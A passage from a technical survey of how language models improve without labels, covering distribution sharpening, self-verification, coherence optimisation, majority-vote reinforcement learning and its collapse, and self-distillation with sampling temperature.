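where L_correct and L_incorrect are the average base-model log-likelihoods of correct and incorrect responses under the current distribution. More sharpening helps when correct responses are likelier on average and hurts when they are less likely. In the five-response example the difference is 0.36 nats, so accuracy at first rises by about 8 percentage points per unit of α.

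The difference can change sign as the distribution narrows. At very high α, only the most likely correct response and the most likely incorrect response matter. Suppose a question has two correct responses with probability 0.25 each, one incorrect response with probability 0.28, and 22 other incorrect responses with probability 0.01 each. If every round squares the current distribution, the probabilities change as follows.

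| | Base model | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent α | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Correct responses | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Likeliest wrong response | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The first round raises accuracy because it removes the rare wrong responses. After that, accuracy falls because the most likely wrong response becomes more probable relative to each correct one. On other questions, accuracy can fall at first and then rise.

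Xiao and colleagues tested 20 MATH questions with a 7-billion-parameter model and exponents from 1 to 16. Among five questions they plotted, accuracy was highest at 16 for one, reached 100% at 2 for another, and peaked between those exponents for the other three. The best single exponent for all 20 questions was 2, but accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than with the best exponent for each question. Some of that gap may be noise, since they picked each question's best exponent after seeing the results.

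*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that sharpening helps only when the base model is reasonably good at the task, and that the gains vary a lot between tasks. Pass@k generally fell as the exponent rose, but a mild exponent of 1.5 improved it. A little sharpening can therefore make the model produce correct reasoning that it rarely samples otherwise, but more sharpening removes variety.

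The example above goes wrong partly because the right answer's probability is split between two routes, while the likeliest wrong response has only one. The right answer is still likelier overall, at 0.50 to 0.28, so sharpening the total probability of each final answer would help in every round. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) proposes this method, which amounts to a soft form of majority voting.

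*Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) uses separate exponents for the reasoning and the answer. On competition mathematics, an exponent of about 4 on the answers gave most of the benefit. An exponent of 1.005 on the reasoning raised the average share of correct candidates from 66.5% to 71.8%. Such a small change can matter because reasoning texts are long. If two texts differ by 200 nats in log-likelihood, adding 0.005 to the exponent multiplies the odds between them by e, or about 2.7.

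### Asking the model to judge its answers

A model can also read its own response and grade it. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how useful these grades are with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the responses that pass the model's own filter minus the accuracy of all its responses. Suppose a model is right 65% of the time and accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The accepted answers are then right about 74% of the time, so the gap is about 9 percentage points. A relative version divides the gain on each prompt by the model's error rate on that prompt before filtering, which gives about 0.25 in this example.

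This separates the value of the filter from other effects of training. In one experiment, two models improved by more than the gap after a round of fine-tuning. They had also learned to write answers in the format the test required.

Song and colleagues drew 128 responses per question from base models of several families. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap on mathematics grew with pretraining compute, perhaps in proportion to its logarithm. Under nearly every grading method, the smallest models and Llama 2 7B had no positive gap, so filtering their own answers would not have helped. When one model graded another, stronger graders increased the gap and stronger generators reduced it, because the stronger generators' mistakes were harder to spot.

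The results also differed between facts and puzzles. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for every model tested, including one with 72 billion parameters that answered 41% correctly. Checking an answer is hard for a model that hasn't learned the fact. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same 72-billion-parameter model got 8.8% right, and filtering raised this by 17 points. Smaller models from the same family gained almost nothing, even though checking a Sudoku is much easier than solving one. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' pretraining data included examples of checking mathematics but not Sudoku, and that these models could not reason well enough to compensate.

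On school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, at similar speeds regardless of size. When the model graded answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", without reasoning first, the gap disappeared after one round. Pass@k rose over the rounds for small k but fell for large k, possibly because the models rejected rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

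Even with a gap of zero, the model may assign a higher likelihood to some wrong answers than to others, or to one correct solution than to another. Further rounds would then keep changing the distribution without improving accuracy, as they would with a biased rater.

### Coherence across prompts

The sharpening account treats each prompt separately. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue instead that the gains come from making a model's answers to different prompts fit together. They define the coherence of a set of answers as their joint log-likelihood:

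χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Each term is the probability that the model gives to an answer after seeing, or training on, the earlier ones.

In their example, a model gives a probability of 0.3 to someone using mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 0.7 is split equally among four combinations: mustard or another sauce on burgers, with ketchup or another sauce on fries. For each food, mayonnaise has a probability of 0.3 and each alternative has 0.35, so sharpening each prompt separately would reject mayonnaise. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, since each other pair has a probability of only 0.175.

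Searching every combination of answers is impractical, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling. They pick a prompt at random, have the model answer it again given its current answers to all the other prompts, and repeat. A debate between two copies of a model is the same procedure with two prompts, because each side rewrites its argument after reading the other's. A related method, internal coherence maximisation, scores each answer given all the others and has matched fine-tuning on correct labels.

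Coherence might lead to accuracy because coherent answers take fewer bits to describe. Suppose there are also N questions with known answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, a set of answers has an overall accuracy that differs from its accuracy on those questions by at most

√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, this is about 32 percentage points for a set that takes 100 bits to describe and 15 points for one that takes 20 bits. A simple pattern that fits the known answers is therefore more likely to hold elsewhere. Pretraining provides this guidance by determining which patterns are simple for the model.

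The proof relies on some correct labels. It is a conjecture that coherence alone would reach the same result, and the supporting experiments are preliminary. A set of answers can also be coherent and wrong, for example if they all follow from the same popular misconception. Qiu and colleagues found that optimising too strongly for coherence made the search settle on a narrow set of answers before it had explored enough, so they optimised moderately and stopped early. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) uses "coherence" differently, to mean consistent answers when the input changes but the task does not, and proves steady improvement under its own assumptions.

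The two explanations are closely related, since maximising coherence is the same as sharpening over one long response that contains the answers to every prompt. Coherence across prompts cannot explain the gains from choosing the likeliest of 50 responses, because that method treats each question separately. It could help explain gains from training, where all prompts share the same parameters.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports evidence that training can do more than sharpen the model's distribution on each prompt separately. Such sharpening cannot be expected to correct a prompt's most common answer when it is wrong, or to produce right answers where none of the samples had one. Yet after a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on its own consensus answers, its most common answers were right more often, and it solved problems that it had failed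 in all 32 earlier attempts. Its pass@k on a fresh set of 64 samples was also higher than the base model's at every k. The model may have applied methods from some problems to others, so these results do not violate the data-processing inequality.

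## Filtering by majority vote

A majority vote sharpens the model's distribution over final answers. The model answers a question several times, and the filter accepts every response that gives the most common answer, even if fewer than half do.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting as a way to improve answers without training. Voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM on grade-school mathematics from 43.0% to 69.2%. The size of the majority also gave a rough measure of the model's confidence. Training on the majority answers gradually destroys that measure, because the model's samples come to agree even when their shared answer is wrong.

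### From calibrated to certain

Suppose a calibrated model answers many two-choice questions, always giving one answer a probability of 0.65 and the other 0.35. The favoured answer is right on 65% of the questions, but a sampled answer is right only 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time. The table shows what happens as training raises the favoured answer's probability on every question.

| Probability of the favoured answer | Sampled answers that are right | Confidence minus accuracy of the favoured answer | Log-loss (nats) |
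|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 54.5% | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 59.0% | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 63.5% | 0.30 | 1.08 |
| 0.99 | 64.7% | 0.34 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 65.0% | 0.35 | infinite |

Accuracy can't rise above 65%, because the vote never changes which answer is most probable. Raising that answer's probability from 0.95 to 1 adds only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, but it makes the log-loss infinite, because the model now gives zero probability to the right answer on 35% of the questions. Full sharpening is still an improvement for someone who wants a single answer to each question, but it removes the information needed to decide which answers to double-check, since the model now gives its answer probability 1 whether it is right or wrong.

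A real vote uses a limited number of samples, which adds another source of error. With seven samples per question, the favoured answer wins the vote 80% of the time, so the winning answer is right on 59% of the questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this sampling error from the error of a model that favours the wrong answer. For two-answer questions, they show that the chance of the vote missing the favoured answer is at most

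e^(−2m(p − ½)²)

where m is the number of samples and p is the favoured answer's probability. With p = 0.65 and 101 samples, that is about 1%. More samples do nothing about the 35% of questions on which the favoured answer is wrong, and the model's own outputs generally can't reveal which questions those are. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with the difficulty of the questions.

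### Where repeated voting leads

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove where repeated voting ends up. They study test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which gives a reward of 1 to each response that agrees with the vote and 0 to the rest. With a KL penalty of weight β for leaving the current model, the best distribution again multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by e^(1/β) and rescales. If the majority answer has a total probability of p, its new probability is

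p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each full round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a probability of 0.65 rises to 0.83, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99 over four rounds.

A single training step covers only part of the distance from p to p′. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The vote returns the same answer in every round.
2. Each step covers at least some fixed fraction η of the distance.

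Under these assumptions p converges to 1 geometrically. Once p is close to 1, each step multiplies the remaining probability of all other answers by at most about 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). In the limit, the model is the base model conditioned on its own initial majority answer:

p_∞(y) = p₀(y)/P₀ if y gives the majority answer, and 0 otherwise

where P₀ is the base model's total probability for that answer. A majority vote therefore acts like an exact check that uses the model's favourite answer as the answer key, and in the five-response example the two give the same result. When the favourite is wrong, the same process removes every correct response.

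The first assumption is reasonable when the vote is large, because the leading answer only becomes more likely. He and colleagues checked it on four mathematics problems with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answer started with 7% to 15% of the samples, never lost its lead, and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps. But their main experiments used only eight samples per problem, and an answer with a 10% share can easily lose a vote that small, so the assumption is weakest on problems where the model is least sure.

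According to the theorem, responses with the majority answer keep their relative odds. This holds if every round reaches the best distribution, which multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, but the proof for partial steps tracks only the answer's total probability. As with an exact check, a policy gradient tends to favour the likelier of two equally rewarded responses, so A could gain on B and C even though all three give the majority answer.

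The theorem also relies on a penalty measured against the current model as it changes. If the penalty were always measured against the base model, with β = 1, a probability of 0.65 would rise to 0.83 and stay there.

### Fine-tuning on the winning answers

The theorem and most experiments on repeated voting concern reinforcement learning, but the older version of the method uses ordinary fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), a model wrote several lines of reasoning for each question, and the experimenters fine-tuned it on all those that reached the most common answer, without using an answer key. For a model with 540 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1% on grade-school mathematics, from 90.0% to 94.4% on the science questions of OpenBookQA, and from 63.4% to 67.9% on a hard test of whether one statement follows from another. According to the version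 published in 2023, training on varied lines of reasoning was critical to these gains.

This kind of training reaches the end point given by the theorem, but not gradually. As with an exact check, one ideal round of filtering is enough, later rounds change nothing, and the odds among A, B and C are better preserved than under a policy gradient.

When each vote uses only a few samples, the effect compounds over rounds. Suppose that each question gets seven samples, the training set keeps one winning response per question, and the model treats all the questions alike. Training then sets the probability of the model's most likely answer to the rate at which that answer wins the vote. A probability of 0.65 becomes 0.80 after one round, 0.97 after two, and more than 0.999 after three.

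It is less clear whether fine-tuning would reproduce the failures that appear after hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a new vote is taken at every step, so a bias that grows slightly each time can build up over the run, whereas one or two rounds of fine-tuning involve only one or two votes per question.

### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems using GRPO and majority votes. For comparison, they trained another copy with the true answers. On three sets of competition problems, the model trained on votes initially matched or outperformed the other copy. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Its entropy also dropped faster than the other copy's.

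Changing the settings affected the timing of the decline more than the outcome. Larger votes made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer samples remained stable for a full pass through the data. Larger votes identify the favoured answer more reliably, so they push the model toward it more consistently. Splitting each batch into updates on one example at a time caused collapse within 20 steps, probably because the later updates relied on votes cast before the earlier updates had changed the model.

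A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. The short delay is unsurprising, because a penalty that weak would let the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of e^200 even if it were always measured against the base model. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

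They conclude that collapse is inevitable. Their runs on other models mostly support this, but the timing varied widely. The base Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters collapsed by step 40. A Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not collapse in the same experiment, but did under harsher settings.

He and colleagues also suggest using the time to collapse as a quick test of a base model. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under voting tended to gain more from training on true answers. They define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those the true answers would give, so the test requires labels, although they describe it as needing none.

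The majority vote was one of five confidence signals they compared as rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with settings tuned separately for each. The other four come from the model's token probabilities.

| Signal | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions that are far from uniform | Slow decline |
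| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short responses |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens in the response | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | A low average entropy of the next-token distributions | Repetitive text |

The product of token probabilities favours short responses, as likelihood filtering does. He and colleagues suggest averaging the log-probabilities to correct this, but the trajectory-level signal in their comparison already uses this average, and it rewarded responses padded with predictable repetition. Majority voting avoids both problems because it depends only on the final answer. Voting and self-certainty were the only signals under which the model did not collapse within one pass through the data.

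### When wrong votes help

To see how confidence rewards affect individual problems, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 mathematics problems for 100 passes. They used the trajectory-level signal as the reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about voting. On 22 problems, the model's greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. The samples with the highest reward on the two corrected problems were usually right from early on, so the corrections did not require new knowledge.

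The gains can go beyond sharpening each problem separately, as they did for the model trained on its own consensus answers. This also happened when He and colleagues trained models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A Qwen2.5 mathematics model with 7 billion parameters got 50.8% right with a vote over 1,024 samples. After training on votes for the same problems, a single sample was right 68.1% of the time. A smaller version of the model rose from 37.3% with a vote to 48.9% with a single sample. The theorem's first assumption must have failed on some of these problems, since the most common answer changed.

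Training on majority answers could improve a model even when those answers were wrong. He and colleagues trained a model only on 32 problems for which the base model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, but the model had improved on two sets of competition problems outside the training set.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. A training step adds up the updates from many problems and applies the total to parameters that all the problems share. They estimate that in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem and does damage mainly when many wrong votes push the parameters in the same direction.

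In tests on five models from the Qwen and Llama families, updates from majority votes pointed in almost exactly the same direction as updates from true answers, after correcting for sampling noise. In the first training batch for a model with 4 billion parameters, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still favoured the right answer on 82% of them.

Wilson and colleagues added artificial errors to the true rewards and found that the pattern of errors mattered more than their number. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random did not change the direction of the average update. They then reversed the same share by a common rule, marking long correct responses as wrong and short incorrect ones as right. This lowered the update's cosine similarity with the true update to 0.29, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Reversing 31% by this rule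 pointed the update away from the true one.

The benefit extended to problems outside the training set. Among 134 hard test problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, its majority answer was correct on 13 of these, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

Training on true answers still improved accuracy more than training on votes. On the full set of 500 test problems, accuracy with a vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes and to 84.5% after training on true answers. The runs were also far too short to test for the collapse that He and colleagues saw at around 1,000 steps. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined to look for it, errors were already building up slightly faster than independent errors would.

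### Why larger training sets can be less stable

Shared parameters can also spread an error to every problem. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on majority votes, came to answer "1" to almost every problem. Only about 2.4% of the true answers were 1, so accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The average reward rose from 1.35 to almost 2.00 because the model's samples nearly always agreed with each other.

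He and colleagues found that this kind of training is safer with fewer problems. They trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training remained stable on sets of 32 and 128, but on sets of 512 or more, rewards consistently rose while accuracy fell. Repeated runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems confirmed the difference. Training on the 40 problems of another competition also avoided collapse.

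Their explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the base model was only 0.057, and it was about twice that with 512 problems. This describes the difference but doesn't explain why the model would start giving the same answer to unrelated problems.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism. Imagine N problems that each have two possible answers, plus and minus. The model's log-odds of answering plus on problem i are

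z_i = u_i + λv

The parameter u_i affects only problem i, while v affects every problem, like a general preference for one answer. λ sets the strength of v's effect. Each problem contributes only 1/N of the training signal, so u_i changes slowly when N is large. But v receives the signal from all the problems, so how fast it changes does not depend on N.

With votes of three samples, the average push on a problem's log-odds is

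F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of plus. The push is toward whichever answer the model already favours. If half the problems lean toward plus and half toward minus, equally strongly, their pushes on v cancel.

Now suppose chance moves v slightly toward plus. The model becomes more confident on problems that lean toward plus and less confident on those that lean toward minus. As long as the favoured answer's probability is below about 0.79, a problem's push strengthens with confidence, so the push from the plus side grows, the push from the minus side shrinks, and v moves further toward plus. Above 0.79, the push weakens with confidence, and the disturbance dies out.

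The outcome depends on whether the problems become confident in their own answers before v grows large enough to flip the minority. More problems make the first process slower and leave the second unchanged. Ding estimates the critical number of problems as

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

Here δ is the size of the initial random disturbance, a is the initial strength of the log-odds, and F* ≈ 0.096 is the largest value of F. In simulations, collapse began when λ²·N·ln[F*/F(a)] reached about 2.6. With λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 0.65 for the favoured answer, this threshold corresponds to about 770 problems. The number falls to about 190 at an initial probability of 0.55 and rises to about 10,000 at 0.75.

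This would fit the experiments of He and colleagues. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems, so the model trained on each problem 600 times in the smallest set but fewer than 40 times in a set of 512. In the larger set, the model's answers would have stayed uncertain for longer while any shared bias grew.

Ding's simulations closely matched the formula. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 problems to 60, close to the predicted inverse-square relation. Increasing the batch size sixteenfold roughly doubled the critical number. When every problem began above the 0.79 threshold, no problem's answer changed, even in runs ten times as long as usual.

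Ding then trained small Transformers, the same type of network as language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In one version, swapping the two halves always reversed the answer, so no parameter could push all the answers the same way. This version collapsed in none of 168 runs. After Ding added a strong shared parameter to it, it collapsed in 335 of 336 runs. This is good evidence that the shared direction causes the collapse, at least in these networks. In an ordinary network at one setting, collapse became more common as the number of problems increased, from none of six runs with 16 problems to all six with 512.

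The theory was much worse at predicting the probability of collapse from measurements of a network before training. Ding's predicted probabilities averaged 46%, but 71% of the runs collapsed. The predictions ranked riskier runs above safer ones fairly well, but they were right only 71% of the time about whether most runs at a given setting would collapse. Always predicting collapse would have been right 73% of the time. One network for which the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared bias collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The predictions were inaccurate partly because they treat how strongly the problems influence each other as fixed, while training changes it.

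Real networks also have more than one shared direction. Ding tried a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across the batch. The bonus stopped the network from always giving the same answer, but accuracy stayed near chance because the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the task.

Ding did not test the formula on a pretrained language model, so developers can't yet use it to determine how many problems are safe. The limits of 128 and 512 come from one model and one collection of mathematics problems, and the theory implies they would change with the model's initial confidence.

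## Self-distillation and sampling temperature

Self-distillation means training a model to imitate itself, an earlier copy of itself, or itself given extra information. It doesn't need a filter. In the simplest case, a model perfectly fitted to unlimited samples of its own output, drawn at a temperature of 1, does not change. Any change comes from factors such as different sampling settings, the limits of training, or information that developers add to the prompt.

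### How temperature compounds

If every round samples whole responses at the same temperature T and the new model fits those samples perfectly, the exponents of 1/T multiply. After t rounds

p_t(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1/T^t)

The table applies this to the five-response example at T = 0.7, where the exponent is 1.43 after one round and 5.95 after five.

| Response | Final answer | Base model | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
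|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.40 | 0.483 | 0.711 | 0.928 |
| B | right | 0.20 | 0.179 | 0.094 | 0.015 |
| C | right | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.002 | near 0 |
| D | wrong | 0.25 | 0.247 | 0.181 | 0.057 |
| E | wrong | 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.012 | 0.0002 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.42 | 1.28 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

A single round at T = 0.7 makes little difference, but after five rounds A has 93% of the probability. The wrong response D is then nearly four times as likely as the correct response B, though it began only slightly ahead. A temperature closer to 1 delays this but doesn't prevent it. At T = 0.9, about 17 rounds have the same effect as five at 0.7.

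Repeated rounds at a temperature above 1 flatten the distribution instead. Five rounds at 1.5 would leave A with a probability of 0.22 and raise C to 0.17, close to an even split among the five responses. Most of a real model's possible responses are nonsense, so an even split among them would be useless.

Because the temperatures multiply, sampling the fifth-round model at a temperature of 5.95 would in principle recover the base model's distribution exactly. In practice it would not, because C's probability has fallen to about four in a million and a real training set would almost certainly have contained no examples of it.

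### Temperature one token at a time

Programs apply temperature to each token as they generate it, and the result differs from the one in the table. Write α for 1/T. At each step the program raises the next-token probabilities to the power α and divides by their sum, Z_t, which depends on the text so far. As *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, a whole response y then has probability

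p(y)^α / (Z₁ · Z₂ · Z₃ · …)

Z_t is small where the model is unsure of the next token, so dividing by it raises the probability of responses that contain uncertain steps. Whole-response temperature doesn't have this effect because it divides every response by the same number.

Token-level and whole-response temperature sampling can favour different responses. The model in the earlier example starts with X (probability 0.6) and one of three equally likely endings, or with Y (0.4) and a single ending. After five ideal rounds at a token-level temperature of 0.7, the model starts with X 92% of the time. With whole-response sampling at the same temperature, it starts with Y 95% of the time, because the response that begins with Y was initially the most likely single response.

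Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe the general pattern. Whole-response sharpening favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations, while token-level temperature favours tokens that lead to many less likely ones. They consider the first preferable for reasoning, where one bad choice can spoil everything after it. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* gives the size of the difference. For two candidate tokens a and b, the whole-response odds equal the token-level odds multiplied by

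e^((1 − α)(H_α(a) − H_α(b)))

H_α(a) is the Rényi entropy of the possible continuations of a, ln(Σ q^α)/(1 − α), where q runs over their probabilities. Like ordinary entropy, it is larger when the probability is more spread out. In the example it is ln 3 after X and zero after Y, so at T = 0.5 whole-response sharpening gives X a third of the odds that token-level temperature does. Computing this correction requires looking ahead at the continuations, so whole-response sampling takes a lot of computation.

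With training, that extra computation can be done just once. In the same paper, Tomihari and Sato used a slow search procedure to draw approximate whole-response samples with α = 4 for 500 mathematics problems, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them without checking the answers. Its accuracy on a separate test rose from 50.8% to 64.3% with ordinary sampling. At a token-level temperature of 0.25, accuracy was 68.3% before training and 72.2% after. Lowering the temperature alone thus gave most of the benefit, and training added about four points. A randomly initialised network got everything wrong with or without sharpening, as expected when likelihood is unrelated to correctness.

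### Forks and locks

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, got much larger gains by combining temperature with truncation, typically with a temperature above 1. They used models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. They discarded empty responses and one-line stubs but never ran the code or checked whether it was correct. They then fine-tuned each model on its own solutions for one round.

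On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent contest problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 rose from 42.4% to 55.3% after self-distillation, and its pass@5 rose from 53.5% to 71.6%. Hard problems improved most, with pass@5 rising from 31.1% to 54.1%. All six models improved on pass@1, by between 2.1 and 12.9 points. Changing the sampling temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct barely helped, as its pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% across the settings tested.

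Their explanation distinguishes two situations that arise while a model writes code. At a "lock", only one token is right, as after "if n ==", but a little probability is spread over many wrong tokens. At a "fork", such as the first line of a function, several continuations could lead to good programs. Any single temperature is a compromise, because lowering it suppresses mistakes at locks but also removes useful variety at forks.

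With truncation, the same sampling settings can affect locks and forks differently. Suppose a program sets the temperature to 1.5, keeps the ten most likely tokens, and then narrows these to the smallest group that makes up at least 90% of the ten tokens' combined probability. The table applies these settings to an invented lock and fork, each with 100 bad tokens that have a probability of 0.001 each.

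| Situation | Token | Base model | After one ideal round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | right token | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Lock | 100 bad tokens together | 0.10 | 0 |
| Fork | first good continuation | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Fork | second good continuation | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Fork | third good continuation | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Fork | 100 bad tokens together | 0.10 | 0 |

At the lock, all the probability ends up on one token. The fork keeps all three good continuations and spreads its probability more evenly among them. Its entropy still falls from 1.67 to 1.04 nats because the bad tokens had contributed much of it, so entropy can fall even when useful variety increases.

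Zhang and colleagues derive both effects from the training loss. At any point in a text, it equals, apart from a constant,

−ln K + (1 − T)·H_{1/T} + T·KL

K is the probability that the model in training gives to the tokens that survived truncation. H_{1/T} is the Rényi entropy of its distribution over those tokens. The last term is the KL divergence from the distribution that produced the samples to the new model's distribution at the same temperature and over the same tokens. Raising K takes probability away from the bad tokens that truncation cut. When T is above 1, the factor 1 − T is negative, so the model also lowers its loss by spreading probability over the tokens that remain. With T = 1 and no truncation, the first two terms vanish and the third is already zero, so training changes nothing.

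One experiment shows that the gains did not depend on good training examples. The researchers sampled the training data at a temperature of 2 without truncation, which would have removed unlikely tokens. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many degenerated into multilingual gibberish. The model trained on them still reached 48.1% on pass@1 and 64.0% on pass@5, as long as truncation was applied at test time.

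Temperature alone doesn't easily explain that result. A model that fitted untruncated samples perfectly would behave like the base model at a different temperature, and no temperature the researchers tried took the base model above 43.5%. Some of the gain probably comes from the trained model not fitting its samples exactly. The comparison with the base model also doesn't rule out every decoding method, because the researchers tested only standard decoders. In the ideal case, a program that chose which tokens to keep at one temperature and then sampled them at a higher one could imitate the trained model.

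These results are still evidence that self-training does not always reduce variety. Extra attempts help only if they differ from one another, and the gap between pass@1 and pass@5 widened for all four Qwen models, from 11.1 to 16.3 points for Qwen3-30B-Instruct. The gap narrowed for Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, although GPT-OSS-20B had little room to improve on pass@5. Five attempts may also be too few to reveal a loss of variety, since Strozzi's base model overtook the trained one only somewhere between 8 and 64 attempts.

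Zhang and colleagues ran only one round, so the effect of further rounds is unknown. In the ideal example, more rounds at the same settings would bring the probabilities of the three good continuations closer to a third each and lose none of them. But a good continuation that fell below the cutoff in the first round would never come back. Sumit and colleagues' loop, which truncated without raising the temperature, lost entropy in every round with no gain in accuracy.

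### Training on the model's full probabilities

Sampled text gives the new model a hard label, meaning a single token, at each position. Developers can instead train it on the old model's full set of probabilities, known as soft labels. This removes sampling noise, and if the new model matched the old one's predictions exactly, nothing would change. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses the case where the match is only approximate.

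Their model fits a curve to data points. It picks the simplest curve whose average squared error is no more than a tolerance ε, and the predictions of that curve become the targets for the next round. The preference for simple curves is called regularisation. One can split any set of targets into a sum of patterns, from smooth to jagged, and a round multiplies the size of each pattern by

d / (c + d)

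where d is large for patterns the model finds simple and c is the strength of the regularisation. With c = 0.1, a smooth pattern with d = 1 keeps 91% of its size in one round and 62% after five. A jagged pattern with d = 0.1 keeps 50% after one round and 3% after five.

The strength c also tends to grow. As the targets shrink, the fixed tolerance ε becomes larger relative to them, so the model can simplify more. Eventually a curve that predicts zero everywhere is within the tolerance, and every later round returns that curve. Mobahi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of rounds before this happens, which is larger when the tolerance is small.

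Removing jagged patterns helps at first if they are mostly noise. When the researchers fitted noisy points from a sine wave, the curve got closer to the true wave and then became too flat. When they trained image classifiers for more than ten rounds on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, accuracy on new pictures also rose and then fell, while accuracy on the original training labels declined. Stopping ordinary training early did not reproduce the effect.

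Each round of self-distillation removes more detail from the fitted curve. This differs from sharpening because the curve's predictions shrink toward zero, whereas a low temperature pushes the highest probability toward one. The proofs assume squared error, but the classifiers behaved much the same with log-loss. For language models, the result is best read as a warning that a model's preference for simple patterns can accumulate even when sampling adds no bias.

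### Learners that sample and learners that choose

Research on how human languages change offers a theory of the same loop with hard labels. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, consider a chain of learners in which each hears some sentences from the previous one, forms a belief about the language, and produces sentences for the next. Every learner starts with the same prior, P(h), the probability it gives to each possible language h before hearing anything. After hearing data d, its belief is

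P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) · P(h)

Suppose the learner now picks a language at random in proportion to this belief. Griffiths and Kalish prove that, after enough generations, the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals its prior probability, whatever language the chain started with. The number of sentences passed on doesn't change this result, but learners who hear more sentences copy their predecessors more faithfully, so the chain takes longer to converge. The proof assumes that the chain can move from any language to any other.

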